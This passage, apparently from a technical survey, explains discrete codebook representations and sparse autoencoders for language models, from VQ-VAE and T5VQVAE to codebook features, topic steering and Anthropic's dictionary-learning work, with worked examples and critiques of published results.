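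*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* solves this with a straight-through gradient. Training computes the gradient of the error at the decoder's input, eₖ, and copies it unchanged to z, as if the lookup had not happened. With the codebook from the opening section, whose entries are (2, 2), (0, 1) and (3, 0), an encoder output of (2, 1) gives the decoder (2, 2). If a smaller second number would reduce the error, training lowers the second number of the encoder's output. Once that number reaches 0.7, the nearest entry is (3, 0), so the decoder receives that instead. The copied gradient is an approximation because it doesn't account for this switch, which also changes the first number from 2 to 3.

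Written as a loss to minimise, the objective is

L = −log p(x|eₖ) + ‖sg[z] − eₖ‖² + β‖z − sg[eₖ]‖²,

where sg, the stop-gradient, treats whatever is in the brackets as a constant. The reconstruction term trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder. The codebook loss in the middle moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the output towards the entry, because otherwise the outputs could keep growing while the entries lagged behind. The 2017 experiments set β to 0.25, and values from 0.1 to 2 gave similar results.

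T5VQVAE updates its entries with a moving average instead of the codebook loss. For each entry, training keeps a running count N of the outputs assigned to it and a running sum m of those outputs:

N ← γN + (1 − γ)n, m ← γm + (1 − γ)Σz, e = m/N.

Here n is the number of outputs in the current batch that are assigned to the entry, and γ is 0.99. Suppose the entry at (2, 2) has N = 10 and m = (20, 20), and ten outputs in a batch, all at (2, 1), are assigned to it. Then N stays at 10, m becomes (20, 19.9) and the entry moves to (2, 1.99), one per cent of the way to the outputs.

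The objective has no KL term because the KL divergence is ln K for every input. The encoder picks one entry with certainty, and the prior gives all K entries equal probability. Since this constant has zero gradient, it can't push the encoder towards an uninformative code the way the KL term does in posterior collapse.

### Entries that fall out of use

Vector quantisation has its own failure mode, codebook collapse, in which the model uses only a few codebook entries. An entry moves only when it is nearest to some encoder output. *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices* (2025) and *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) point out that neither the codebook loss nor the moving average prevents entries from going unused.

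*Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the encoder. An update for one input slightly changes the encoder's output for every other input. Some outputs leave the cell of the entry that used to represent them, and the entry stays where it was because no output selects it. An experiment in *NSVQ* (2026) fits this account. The experiment started with a fully trained continuous autoencoder and placed the entries at the centres of clusters in the autoencoder's codes. Even with this favourable start, the model used fewer and fewer entries as training went on.

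A common remedy is to move idle entries. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) describes a version that checks the codebook every 100 training steps and moves any entry averaging less than one assignment per step to a random encoder output. All 512 entries were then in use, but some were used more often than others, so their perplexity was about 437. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) interprets perplexity as the effective number of entries.

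Other remedies use codebook entries with fewer dimensions, or drop the learned codebook and round each coordinate to fixed levels. SimVQ passes all the entries through a shared linear map, so updating one entry moves the rest too. Lu and colleagues note that methods that use almost the full codebook still differ widely in final performance.

### One entry for every token

T5's encoder produces a vector for each token of the input. Its decoder uses these vectors through cross-attention, which computes a weighted sum of them for each word the decoder generates. T5VQVAE replaces each vector with the nearest of 10,000 codebook entries before cross-attention. Optimus, by contrast, represents the whole sentence with a single vector of 32 or 768 coordinates.

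A codebook with K entries allows Kⁿ possible sequences of length n. For nine tokens and 10,000 entries that is 10³⁶ sequences, and specifying one of them takes about 120 bits. The code also gets longer as the sentence does, while Optimus uses the same number of coordinates for long and short sentences.

The decoder may be unable to distinguish all of these sequences. The cross-attention formula Zhang gives for T5VQVAE adds no position information to the entries, and a weighted sum doesn't depend on their order. The encoder therefore has to choose different entries for the dog that chases and the dog that is chased, as with the additive codes in the opening section. It could do so because its vectors depend on context.

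### What the entries record

Zhang trained T5VQVAE and several older autoencoders on the short science explanations from the previous section. The scores below are for test sentences. BLEURT is a learned measure of similarity in meaning, and Della is a transformer VAE with latent variables in every layer.

| Model | BLEU | BLEURT | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder (LSTM) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 5.10 |
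| Optimus, 32 coordinates | 0.61 | 0.29 | 2.36 |
| Optimus, 768 coordinates | 0.68 | 0.48 | 1.91 |
| Della, 768 coordinates | 0.72 | 0.21 | 1.51 |
| T5VQVAE, small | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1.58 |
| T5VQVAE, base | 0.82 | 0.62 | 2.11 |

T5VQVAE reproduced its input best, although Della had the lowest perplexity. On mathematical expressions like those in training, Della scored slightly higher than the base T5VQVAE (BLEU of 1.00 against 0.98). T5VQVAE did better on expressions with an added equality (0.85 against 0.79) and on ones with unfamiliar variables (0.62 against 0.55).

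Some of the autoencoder's errors are consistent with the entries recording words better than their positions. It reconstructed "Electricity causes less pollution than gasoline" as "gasoline causes less gasoline than gasoline", and it produced "a heart thinner" when reconstructing a sentence about blood thinners.

Zhang measured how well the model disentangled semantic roles by counting the codebook entries it used for each role-content pair, treating fewer as better. "Animal" had three entries as the doer, three as the thing acted on and four in another role. "Not" had two, "are" six and "is" 24. The count mostly tests whether a word has a stable code. A model that gave "animal" the same entry in every role would get a perfect score for that word, even though the entry would contain no information about the word's role.

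T5VQVAE may be close to that case. The distances between the entries for "animal" are also identical for the doer and the thing acted on. *Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders* plots the codes for one word in different roles and describes their complete overlap as poor disentanglement. The decoder can still get most roles right in this corpus, because animals require food, not the reverse.

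### Paths and sums

The formula for interpolation smoothness, the score from the previous section in which a higher value means a straighter path, is

smoothness = average of d(s₀, s₁) / Σ d(sₜ, sₜ₊₀.₁).

Here s₀ is the starting sentence, s₁ the target and d the Word Mover's Distance, which is how far the words of one sentence must move in word-vector space to match those of the other. Over 100 sentence pairs, T5VQVAE averaged 0.65, while Optimus averaged 0.22 with 32 coordinates and 0.21 with 768.

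The table paraphrases one path from each model. Both were meant to lead from birds with a speckled brown colour to mammals without wings.

| Sentence | T5VQVAE | Optimus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | some birds are speckled brown | some birds have scales |
| 2 | some birds lack speckled brown feathers | some birds are speckled brown |
| 3 | some mammals lack speckled wings | some mammals have wings |
| 4 | most mammals lack wings | most birds lack wings |
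| 5 | | most insects have wings |
| 6 | | most mammals lack wings |

T5VQVAE changes the animal once and keeps the negation after introducing it. Optimus begins with birds that have scales and produces the starting sentence only at its second step. It then goes from birds to mammals, back to birds, to insects and finally to mammals.

The score measures how direct a path is, not how gradual, so a path that repeats the starting sentence and then jumps to the target scores a perfect 1.

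The two models also build their paths differently. Optimus decodes points on a straight line. T5VQVAE has no codes between its entries, so at each position and each step t, Zhang's rule picks the entry eⱼ with the lowest value of

(1 − t)‖e_previous − eⱼ‖ + t‖e_target − eⱼ‖.

Taken literally, this rule can't produce a gradual path. Suppose the previous and target entries are 10 apart and t is 0.2. The weighted sum of distances is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the previous entry and 5 for an entry halfway between the two. By the triangle inequality, the rule always picks the previous entry when t is below 0.5 and the target entry when t is above it. All positions would therefore switch around t = 0.5, leaving at most one sentence between the start and the target. The published path has two, so the software probably used another rule, such as one based on squared distances. This makes it hard to tell how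 much of the 0.65 comes from the latent space and how much from the way the path was built.

Zhang gives examples of arithmetic and single edits but no success rates. Adding the codes of two sentences, one about animals matching the colour of their environment and one about animals needing respiration to survive, gave "animals are likely to survive / to survive in their environment". Optimus produced a sentence about animals evolving from animals with an instinct. But "the milky way is a kind of galaxy" plus "a rock is usually a solid" gave "the milky way is usually a solid". The sum splices together words from both sentences, whether or not the result is true.

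Edits at a single position were more local. In "an animal requires warmth in cold environments", changing one code turned "animal" into "organism" or "object", and changing another turned "requires" into "needs" or "wants". Changing one coordinate of Optimus rewrote most of the sentence, partly because each coordinate describes the whole sentence, whereas a position in T5VQVAE belongs to one token.

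### Drawing a conclusion from two premises

In the inference task, a model reads two premises from EntailmentBank and writes the conclusion. Zhang compared T5VQVAE with ordinary T5 and with T5bottleneck, a version of T5 with a continuous sentence-level bottleneck.

| Model | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| T5, base | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| T5, small | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| T5VQVAE, base | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| T5bottleneck, base | 0.35 | −0.20 |
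| T5VQVAE, small | 0.11 | −1.23 |
| Della, 768 coordinates | 0.09 | −1.09 |
| Optimus, 768 coordinates | 0.08 | −1.21 |

The base T5VQVAE performs much better than Optimus, but the small one is barely better than Optimus, although ordinary T5 does well at both sizes. Zhang also reports that T5VQVAE beats all the VAEs at deriving mathematical expressions, which is true on three of the five test sets. On expressions like those in training, Optimus scored 0.79 and the base T5VQVAE 0.76, and the two tied on another set.

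Zhang also edited the codes directly. Given "a shark is a kind of fish" and "a fish is a kind of aquatic animal", replacing the code for "fish" in the second premise with the code for "shark" gave "a shark is a kind of aquatic animal". This is encouraging evidence that the codes are reusable, because a code taken from one sentence worked in another. However, the researcher did the reasoning by choosing which code to replace. Other conclusions were faulty, including one in which sound travelled fastest "through gas and gas".

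### Coding syntax from coarse to fine

T5VQVAE gives every token the same kind of code. HRQ-VAE, the model in *Hierarchical Sketch Induction for Paraphrase Generation* (Hosking, Tang and Lapata, 2022), instead represents a whole sentence, using a short sequence of codes for its form and a separate continuous vector for its meaning. It learns to separate the two by reconstructing each sentence from a paraphrase, which supplies the meaning, and a sentence of similar form, which supplies the syntax.

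The syntax codes come from residual quantisation. Suppose the nearest entry to the earlier vector (2, 1) in the first codebook is (2, 2), which leaves an error of (0, −1). A second codebook with smaller entries might contain (0, −0.8), which brings the sum to (2, 1.2), and a third codebook approximates the remaining error of (0, −0.2). HRQ-VAE has three codebooks of 16 entries each. To make the early codes carry the coarse information, training initialises each later codebook with smaller entries and sometimes drops the later levels.

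To write a paraphrase, a small network predicts the codes from the meaning, one level at a time. Beam search keeps the most promising partial sequences at each level and extends them. This search needs a finite list of options at every step, which a Gaussian code doesn't provide.

In the examples, the first code mostly determined the question word, such as "what" or "how", while later codes determined details such as the choice between "a body" and "the body". Hosking and colleagues scored the paraphrases with iBLEU, which rewards agreement with human paraphrases and penalises copying the input. On the Paralex question collection, HRQ-VAE scored 24.93, compared with 20.47 for a Gaussian VAE and 19.07 for an ordinary VQ-VAE. Supplying the ideal codes raised HRQ-VAE's score to 34.85, so the network often predicted worse ones.

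Replacing the three codebooks with a single one of 48 entries lowered the score by 8.84 points when the ideal codes were available. Hosking and colleagues present this as evidence for the hierarchy, since both versions store 48 vectors. But the three codebooks allow 16³ = 4,096 combinations, compared with 48 for the single codebook, so the drop may come mainly from having fewer combinations.

### Is it discreteness that helps?

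T5VQVAE differs from Optimus in its language model, in the number of vectors per sentence and in its use of a codebook. In the inference results, replacing Optimus with T5bottleneck, which has no codebook, raises BLEU from 0.08 to 0.35. T5VQVAE scores 0.11 higher than T5bottleneck, and ordinary T5, whose token vectors are continuous and unrestricted, scores another 0.11 higher. Most of the advantage over Optimus therefore seems to come from T5 and the token-level code. To isolate the codebook's effect, T5VQVAE would still need to be compared with a T5 whose continuous token codes carry no more information than T5VQVAE's codebook entries.

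With the small T5, increasing the codebook from 2,000 to 22,000 entries also raised the reconstruction BLEU from 0.73 to 0.83.

In closer comparisons, discrete codes were no more accurate than continuous ones. In the 2017 paper, a continuous VAE with the same architecture needed 4.51 bits per dimension to encode small images, while the VQ-VAE needed 4.67. The plain VQ-VAE also scored below the Gaussian VAE on all three of Hosking and colleagues' datasets. Discrete codes may still be worth using because they are easy to list, swap and predict.

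Recent language models use codebooks for prediction. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, average the hidden states of four tokens, split the average into segments and learn a codebook of 64 entries for each segment. Their model, ConceptLM, predicts the next of these quantised "concepts" and uses it to help predict the next tokens. ContextLM also works with groups of tokens but doesn't predict an explicit concept. With a GPT-2 of 774 million parameters, average perplexity on four text collections was 36.35 for the ordinary model, 31.80 for ContextLM and 29.61 for ConceptLM. At 1.5 billion parameters, ContextLM did slightly better than ConceptLM, with 25.93 against 26.38. Most of the improvement over the ordinary model therefore doesn't require a codebook.

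The Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) extends the method to 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion tokens. The model reached the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B after 51.3 per cent of the tokens, though it is larger. It used 85 per cent of the computation of an ordinary model of its own size and came close to the same loss. Its concepts are not fully discrete, because the model predicts a probability for each entry and passes the weighted average of the entries to the decoder. The training target is also continuous, since it is the vector from before quantisation.

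### Discrete codes for reasoning

Language models often solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which takes many tokens. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace these steps with a few codebook entries. They render the written steps as an image, compress it with the encoder of a text-recognition model and quantise the result with a codebook of 10,000 entries. They then add the entries to a language model's vocabulary and train the model to write a sequence of them before its answer. A separate decoder turns the entries back into text for people to read.

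Qwen3-4B correctly answered 62.2 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K-Aug, using about 6.5 entries per problem. It reached 83.1 per cent with a written chain of thought averaging 120 tokens, and 27.4 per cent with no intermediate steps. CoLaR, a method with continuous codes, reached 40.0 per cent.

Discrete codes seem to help here mainly in training. Chang and colleagues used a version of the model that also accepts images to compare their method with Render-of-Thought, which also compresses rendered steps but keeps the codes continuous. Render-of-Thought averaged 55.4 per cent across four test sets, and the discrete method averaged 57.3 per cent after supervised training. Reinforcement learning then raised the discrete method to 63.2 per cent. Standard reinforcement learning applies directly because the model chooses its entries one at a time, like words.

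Chang and colleagues call the codes interpretable because the decoded steps usually contain the right arithmetic. In one example, the decoder changed Eliza into Ethan and referred to "extra comic pays", but still calculated 400 + 60. In another, it turned metres into miles. The decoder learned to write plausible solutions and may supply some of the text itself, so a readable solution doesn't prove that the model followed those steps. A more direct test would be to replace the entry that seems to stand for one number with the entry for another and check whether the answer changes to match.

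## Discrete codes inside every layer of a transformer

Swapping one code for another is most informative when the researcher already knows how the model should respond. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) ran this test in *Codebook Features*, using a transformer that had learned to imitate a simple machine they had designed. Their codebooks sit inside the language model's layers, so there is no separate decoder that could fill in plausible text.

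### Choosing codes and adding them up

Each transformer layer has attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total for the token, called the residual stream. Tamkin and colleagues put a codebook after each attention head, each MLP block, or both, which restricts what those components can add to the residual stream.

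The method compares a component's output a with every code cᵢ by cosine similarity,

sim(a, cᵢ) = a·cᵢ / (|a||cᵢ|),

which depends on the angle between the two vectors and ignores their lengths. It then replaces a with the sum of the k most similar codes. For the vector (2, 1) and the toy codebook from the opening section, the similarities are 0.95 for (2, 2), 0.45 for (0, 1) and 0.89 for (3, 0). With k = 1 the result is (2, 2). With k = 2 it is (2, 2) + (3, 0) = (5, 2), which is a poor copy. The sum of (0, 1) and (3, 0) would be much closer, but the method scores each code separately and doesn't look for the best pair. Training has to compensate by changing the codes and the outputs they replace.

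With k = 1, this is vector quantisation with a different measure of distance. With a larger k, it resembles sparse coding, because the result is a sum of a few directions. An SAE can give each direction any non-negative weight, but here exactly k codes have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.

Tamkin and colleagues see two advantages in on-or-off coefficients. Researchers don't have to decide whether a feature with strength 0.52 counts as present. Information also can't be spread across many weak activations that a researcher would overlook, since an inactive code adds nothing. The drawback is that many properties, such as how positive a review is, come in degrees, so the model would have to represent them with several codes or spread them over neighbouring tokens.

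The bottleneck is very tight. Choosing one of 10,000 codes conveys at most 14 bits, and choosing eight conveys at most 91, whereas a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can hold 16,384 bits.

Training starts from an existing language model and fine-tunes all of it with the codebooks in place. The loss is

L = L_LM + MSE(C(a), sg[a]),

where L_LM is the usual error in predicting the next token, C(a) is the codebook's output, MSE is the mean squared error and sg is again the stop-gradient. The second term works like T5VQVAE's codebook loss in the previous section's objective. Without it the codes tend to grow, because cosine similarity ignores length. There is no commitment loss, so the rest of the model learns purely from predicting text through the bottleneck.

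### A machine with a hundred states

The machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten randomly chosen exits, and the machine takes each with probability 0.1. The training data are random walks written as 128 digits with no separators, so the states 18, 00 and 39 appear as 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit, the transformer has to pair up the digits, identify the current state and work out which states can follow. It has four layers with four attention heads each, and uses vectors of 128 numbers.

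Tamkin and colleagues concentrated on a model with k = 1 and a codebook of 10,000 codes after every attention head and MLP block. In the last three MLP blocks they found "state codes", which fire on the second digit of a particular state, such as the 0 of state 40. Other codes fire on a particular digit when it follows a particular state. The machine allows only 686 such combinations, because the ten states that can follow a given state often share a first digit.

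For each state code, Tamkin and colleagues found the single neuron that best detected the same state, with its threshold set to catch the same share of the state's occurrences as the code. They compared precision, the share of firings in which the state was present. Average precision was 97.1 per cent for the codes and 70.5 per cent for the neurons.

Comparing the codes with single neurons is a weak test, because under superposition a linear probe that combines many neurons might have detected the states just as well. A layer with 128 neurons could also represent each of the 100 states with its own neuron. The 686 combinations of state and digit outnumber the neurons, so they are better evidence that codes can separate superposed features.

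In later layers, more of the codes fire on several states. States that share a code tend to have similar predictions for the next digit, which suggests that the model stops tracking the exact state once only the prediction is needed. A code in a later layer may therefore represent a group of states with similar predictions, which differs from the symbols the researchers designed.

Most of the codes went unused. The first MLP block used 11 of its 10,000 codes, about one per digit, and no MLP codebook used more than 1,027. But starting with smaller codebooks made the model less accurate.

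### Swapping one state for another

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether the model used the state codes by replacing the active code with another state's code and recomputing the rest of the network. If the machine was in state 40 and they inserted the code for state 18, a model that used the codes should predict transitions out of state 18.

Changing the state codes in the MLP blocks moved the predictions almost all the way to those for the new state, averaged over 500 random swaps. Swapping the codes for a state and a following digit made the two sets of predictions nearly identical. Changing the code in only one MLP block, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect, so the model seems to store the state in several MLP blocks at once.

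Menon and Krueger (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained SAEs on models of artificial languages and found that latents which correlated with known features did not always affect the model's computation. SAE latents may differ from codebook codes in this respect because the model was already trained without having to use them. In the codebook model, an MLP block can pass on its output only as a code, so later layers have to learn to use the codes.

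The swaps show that the model has symbols it can exchange, but they give little evidence about whether it composes them. Each state is a single unit, without parts that could vary separately, as a doer and an action can. Some attention codes fire on every state that begins with the same digit, and the model might combine them with information about the second digit to identify the state. Tamkin and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it.

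### The loss of accuracy

The model with these readable codes was also the worst at imitating the machine:

| Location of codebooks | k | Next-digit accuracy (%) | Valid transitions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.36 | 96.77 |
| Attention | 1 | 46.33 | 96.39 |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 45.27 | 63.65 |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 46.04 | 76.32 |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 46.32 | 91.53 |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 46.38 | 95.82 |

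Next-digit accuracy hardly varies, partly because the machine moves at random, so even a perfect model would often guess wrong. The share of valid transitions is more informative. More than a third of the transitions made by the model with k = 1 were invalid, but choosing the next state at random would make 90 per cent of them invalid, so the model had learned much of the machine's structure.

Raising k recovers most of the lost performance, but at k = 128 each component activates as many codes as the layer has neurons. Tamkin and colleagues report the precision and swapping results only for k = 1, so it is unclear whether a single code would still determine the state when 127 others are active. The model with codes only in attention performs almost as well as the original, but its MLP blocks, where the other model stored the state, are unrestricted.

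### Language models and topic steering

Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned two models of ordinary English, a one-layer, 21-million-parameter model of children's stories and a 24-layer, 410-million-parameter model of Wikipedia articles. In the children's story model, adding codebooks after the MLP blocks did not reduce next-token accuracy, which was 59.47 per cent with codebooks and 59.27 per cent in a model fine-tuned without them.

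The Wikipedia model lost more accuracy, falling from 50.52 to 46.68 per cent with eight active codes per attention head, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters (46.75). With codebooks after the MLP blocks and k = 100, accuracy fell to 42.47 per cent. Splitting each MLP output into 16 pieces, with 64 active codes for each piece, raised accuracy to 48.46 per cent, but this uses 1,024 active codes for a vector of 1,024 numbers.

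In the Wikipedia model from Stanford AI Lab's *Codebook Features*, some codes fired on months after a preposition, on names beginning with B or on years in the 2000s. Tamkin and colleagues wrote search patterns for some of these features and found that the codes matched the patterns with over 30 per cent higher average precision than the best neurons. They chose the features by looking for codes that seemed interpretable, so the comparison favours the codes. They also say that many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at a glance.

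For the steering test, the researchers looked for codes that fired on more than half the tokens of a passage and seemed to track its topic. They then switched these codes on at every token while the model wrote, replacing either one or all eight of the active codes in each attention head that had a topic code. The table gives the percentage of the Wikipedia model's texts that mentioned the topic.

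| Topic | No change | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

In one example, a text that began "The war was fought" turned into a description of a video game. The codes clearly influence the topic, but the scoring was crude. A text counted as on topic if it contained any word from a short list, such as "game" for video games, or "player" or "league" for football. Tamkin and colleagues did not score how coherent the steered texts were.

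The largest effects also come from replacing all eight codes with copies of the topic code, which is unusual because the model normally adds eight different codes. This multiplies one direction by eight, which the codebook can't do by itself. Replacing a single code is closer to normal operation, and it added only 15 percentage points for films and 12.5 for songs. *Codebook Features* (2024), the conference version, also reports steering the gender of pronouns.

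### A retrained model is a different model

Even a perfect set of codes would describe only the fine-tuned model. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they are interpreting a new network, which often performs slightly worse than the original. Finding a football code in the new network therefore doesn't establish that the original 410-million-parameter model represents football in the same way.

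They tested how much the fine-tuning matters by leaving the language model frozen and training only the codebooks, either to predict the next token or to reconstruct the activations. They also tried codebooks in a model that started from random weights. All the codebooks in this comparison were on the attention heads. The figures are percentages of valid transitions for the state machine and next-token accuracy for the other two.

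| Training | State machine | Children's stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pretrained model and codebooks | 96.39 | 57.91 | 46.16 |
| Whole model from random weights | 52.35 | 55.67 | 38.53 |
| Codebooks only, for prediction | 58.48 | 47.08 | 31.22 |
| Codebooks only, for reconstruction | 43.44 | 51.73 | 28.35 |

On both kinds of English text, the frozen model with codebooks did worse than a model trained from random weights to use them. If the codes had simply listed states that the original model already used, the frozen model should have worked almost as well with them as without them. Fine-tuning seems to reorganise the model to fit the bottleneck.

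The frozen models may have had discrete structure despite their poor results. Tamkin and colleagues did not tune every variant thoroughly. The Wikipedia model also has 384 attention heads, each with its own codebook, so small errors in early layers can build up. Errors can also build up when researchers insert several SAEs at once. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, put seven SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B and measured a loss of 7.83 nats per token. Training small corrections to the language model's weights, with the SAEs frozen, reduced the loss to 2.78.

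Chen and colleagues trained the corrections to make the model with SAEs predict the same tokens as the original. The corrections also brought its activations slightly closer to the original's, but Chen and colleagues still list the change to the model as a limitation. Tamkin and colleagues did not measure how far fine-tuning moved the codebook models' activations from those of the original models. Fitting a codebook to a finished model's activations, as in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), avoids changing the model but leaves open whether the model uses the codes.

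### Models with a sparse bottleneck from the start

More recent work has mostly built sparsity into new models instead of repeating the state-machine experiment. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) criticise codebook features for altering the architecture and slowing the model down. With codebooks, the 410-million-parameter model generated text 69 per cent more slowly, or 51 per cent more slowly with a faster search for the nearest codes. They instead make neurons and attention units compete during training and remove the competition afterwards, which leaves an ordinary transformer. They also object that the evidence for codebook features is mostly qualitative, a criticism that fits the language-model examples better than the state-machine tests.

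Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, keep only the 64 largest values of the hidden state in all but the last two layers. They train the model this way from the beginning, so there is no earlier model that the features could misrepresent. In the largest version, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was 32.62 per cent, compared with 64.06 per cent for an ordinary model. Their description of the two models' accuracy as largely on par is therefore too generous.

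The closest successor is the ParityTransformer, described in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026). It has a sparse bottleneck before every MLP block, and the largest version has 1.3 billion parameters. Unlike codebook features, its active features each have a strength. The MLP block receives only these features, so it can't use any information they leave out. Attention isn't restricted to the features and can still pass that information along.

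Mack and colleagues compute each feature direction from the feature's index number instead of learning it, using a formula that makes every pair of directions nearly perpendicular. This saves the memory that a large learned dictionary would need in every layer. It also strengthens the objection about retraining, because the model learned to put recognisable concepts on directions that were fixed in advance. Interpretable codes in a model trained through a bottleneck may therefore reflect how the model adapted to the bottleneck, and a model without one might arrange the same concepts differently.

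Mack and colleagues estimate that training the 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer costs 8 to 14 times as much as training an ordinary transformer to similar ability. They compared its features with the latents of SAEs trained on ordinary models with about the same prediction error. On three tasks, including choosing the right pronoun and completing a range of years with a larger number, changing the model's answer took fewer edits to the ParityTransformer's features than to the SAEs' latents. But the SAEs scored higher when a language model described what each feature meant.

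## Sparse features from a one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Before settling on SAEs, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also tried to build sparsity into the language model itself. They gave this up because single neurons still represented several unrelated things, even when only one neuron was allowed to be active at a time (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*).

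They illustrate the reason with a model that has a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly but splits its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model splits its probability equally between two tokens in every context, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires in two contexts. Bricken and colleagues left the language model unchanged and separated the features afterwards.

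### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE approximates an activation x as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of learned directions:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

The directions d₁ to d_F are the dictionary. The encoder computes each weight in one step,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ),

where wᵢ and cᵢ are learned and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The encoder has its own direction wᵢ because dictionary directions can overlap. Suppose d₁ is (1, 0) and d₂ is (0.8, 0.6). A reading along d₁ gives 0.8 when only the second feature is present, which is a false alarm. If w₁ is (1, −4/3) instead, the reading is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

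The training loss in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, is the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

Each training step encodes a batch of activations, decodes them, computes this loss and adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce it. The first term shrinks as the copy becomes more accurate, and the second is the L1 penalty, scaled by λ. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because the SAE could otherwise halve every weight and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the copy.

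SAEs also have a version of codebook collapse, in which some latents no longer fire on any input. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these "dead" latents to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly.

Bricken and colleagues preferred this encoder to slower, more exact algorithms, partly because a stronger method might recover features that the language model cannot extract. An SAE's encoder has much the same form as an MLP block, so it should be about as good as the model at extracting features.

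### Why the L1 penalty shrinks the code

The penalty shrank the copy of (2, 1) in the opening section, and a single latent is enough to show why. Suppose its direction has length one and the activation contains that direction with strength a. The SAE minimises (a − f)² + λf, and setting the derivative to zero gives

f = a − λ/2.

With λ = 1, a strength of 3 becomes 2.5, and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0. The first change only makes the copy worse, while the second is useful because it removes a weak latent. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, known as L0, but that number doesn't change when a weight changes slightly, so it gives training no gradient. L1 does give a gradient, but it penalises strength as well as number, and Templeton and colleagues believe the resulting shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs.

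*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and describes several alternatives. A Gated SAE selects the active latents with one calculation and estimates their strengths with another, so encouraging sparsity needn't reduce the strengths.

A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. With a threshold of 0.5, an encoder output of 0.4 becomes 0 and an output of 0.6 stays at 0.6. The training loss directly penalises L0, the number of active latents. The jump at the threshold provides no useful gradient for learning the threshold, so training approximates one by treating the jump as slightly blurred.

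A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps only the k largest values for each token. Suppose the encoder's outputs are 5, 4 and 3 for one token and 2, 0.5 and 0.1 for another. With k = 2, TopK discards the 3 and keeps the 0.5. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both tokens, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

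None of these is best on every measure. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but it had mixed results against JumpReLU on how well Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, still predicted text. TopK can also recover far fewer features if k is poorly chosen. In an experiment with 128 known artificial features, it recovered 98.4 per cent of them at k = 20 and 23.4 per cent at k = 50.

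All the variants keep the linear decoder and its assumption that each feature corresponds to a fixed direction. A latent for "dog" adds a multiple of the same vector whether the dog is asleep, barking or part of a metaphor, and no other latent can rotate that vector. Because the multiple can't be negative, two opposites on one axis need two latents. Concepts arranged in a circle don't fit a single direction.

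### An Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its MLP activations, and mostly analysed an SAE with 4,096 latents.

One latent, described as an Arabic-script feature, fires on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. This script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25 per cent when the latent is barely active to 98 per cent when its activation is above 5. The latent sometimes fails to fire on the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", and a different Arabic latent fires there instead.

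The neuron with the most similar activity fired on a mixture of non-English languages, so a search through single neurons would have missed the feature. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and an SAE on that model contained a very similar latent (correlation 0.91).

These results might still reflect patterns in the text that the model represents but does not use. Bricken and colleagues therefore tested how the latent affects the model's output, which the SAE never receives during training. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the latent at its maximum observed value. In experiments like this, the generated text matched their interpretation of the latent.

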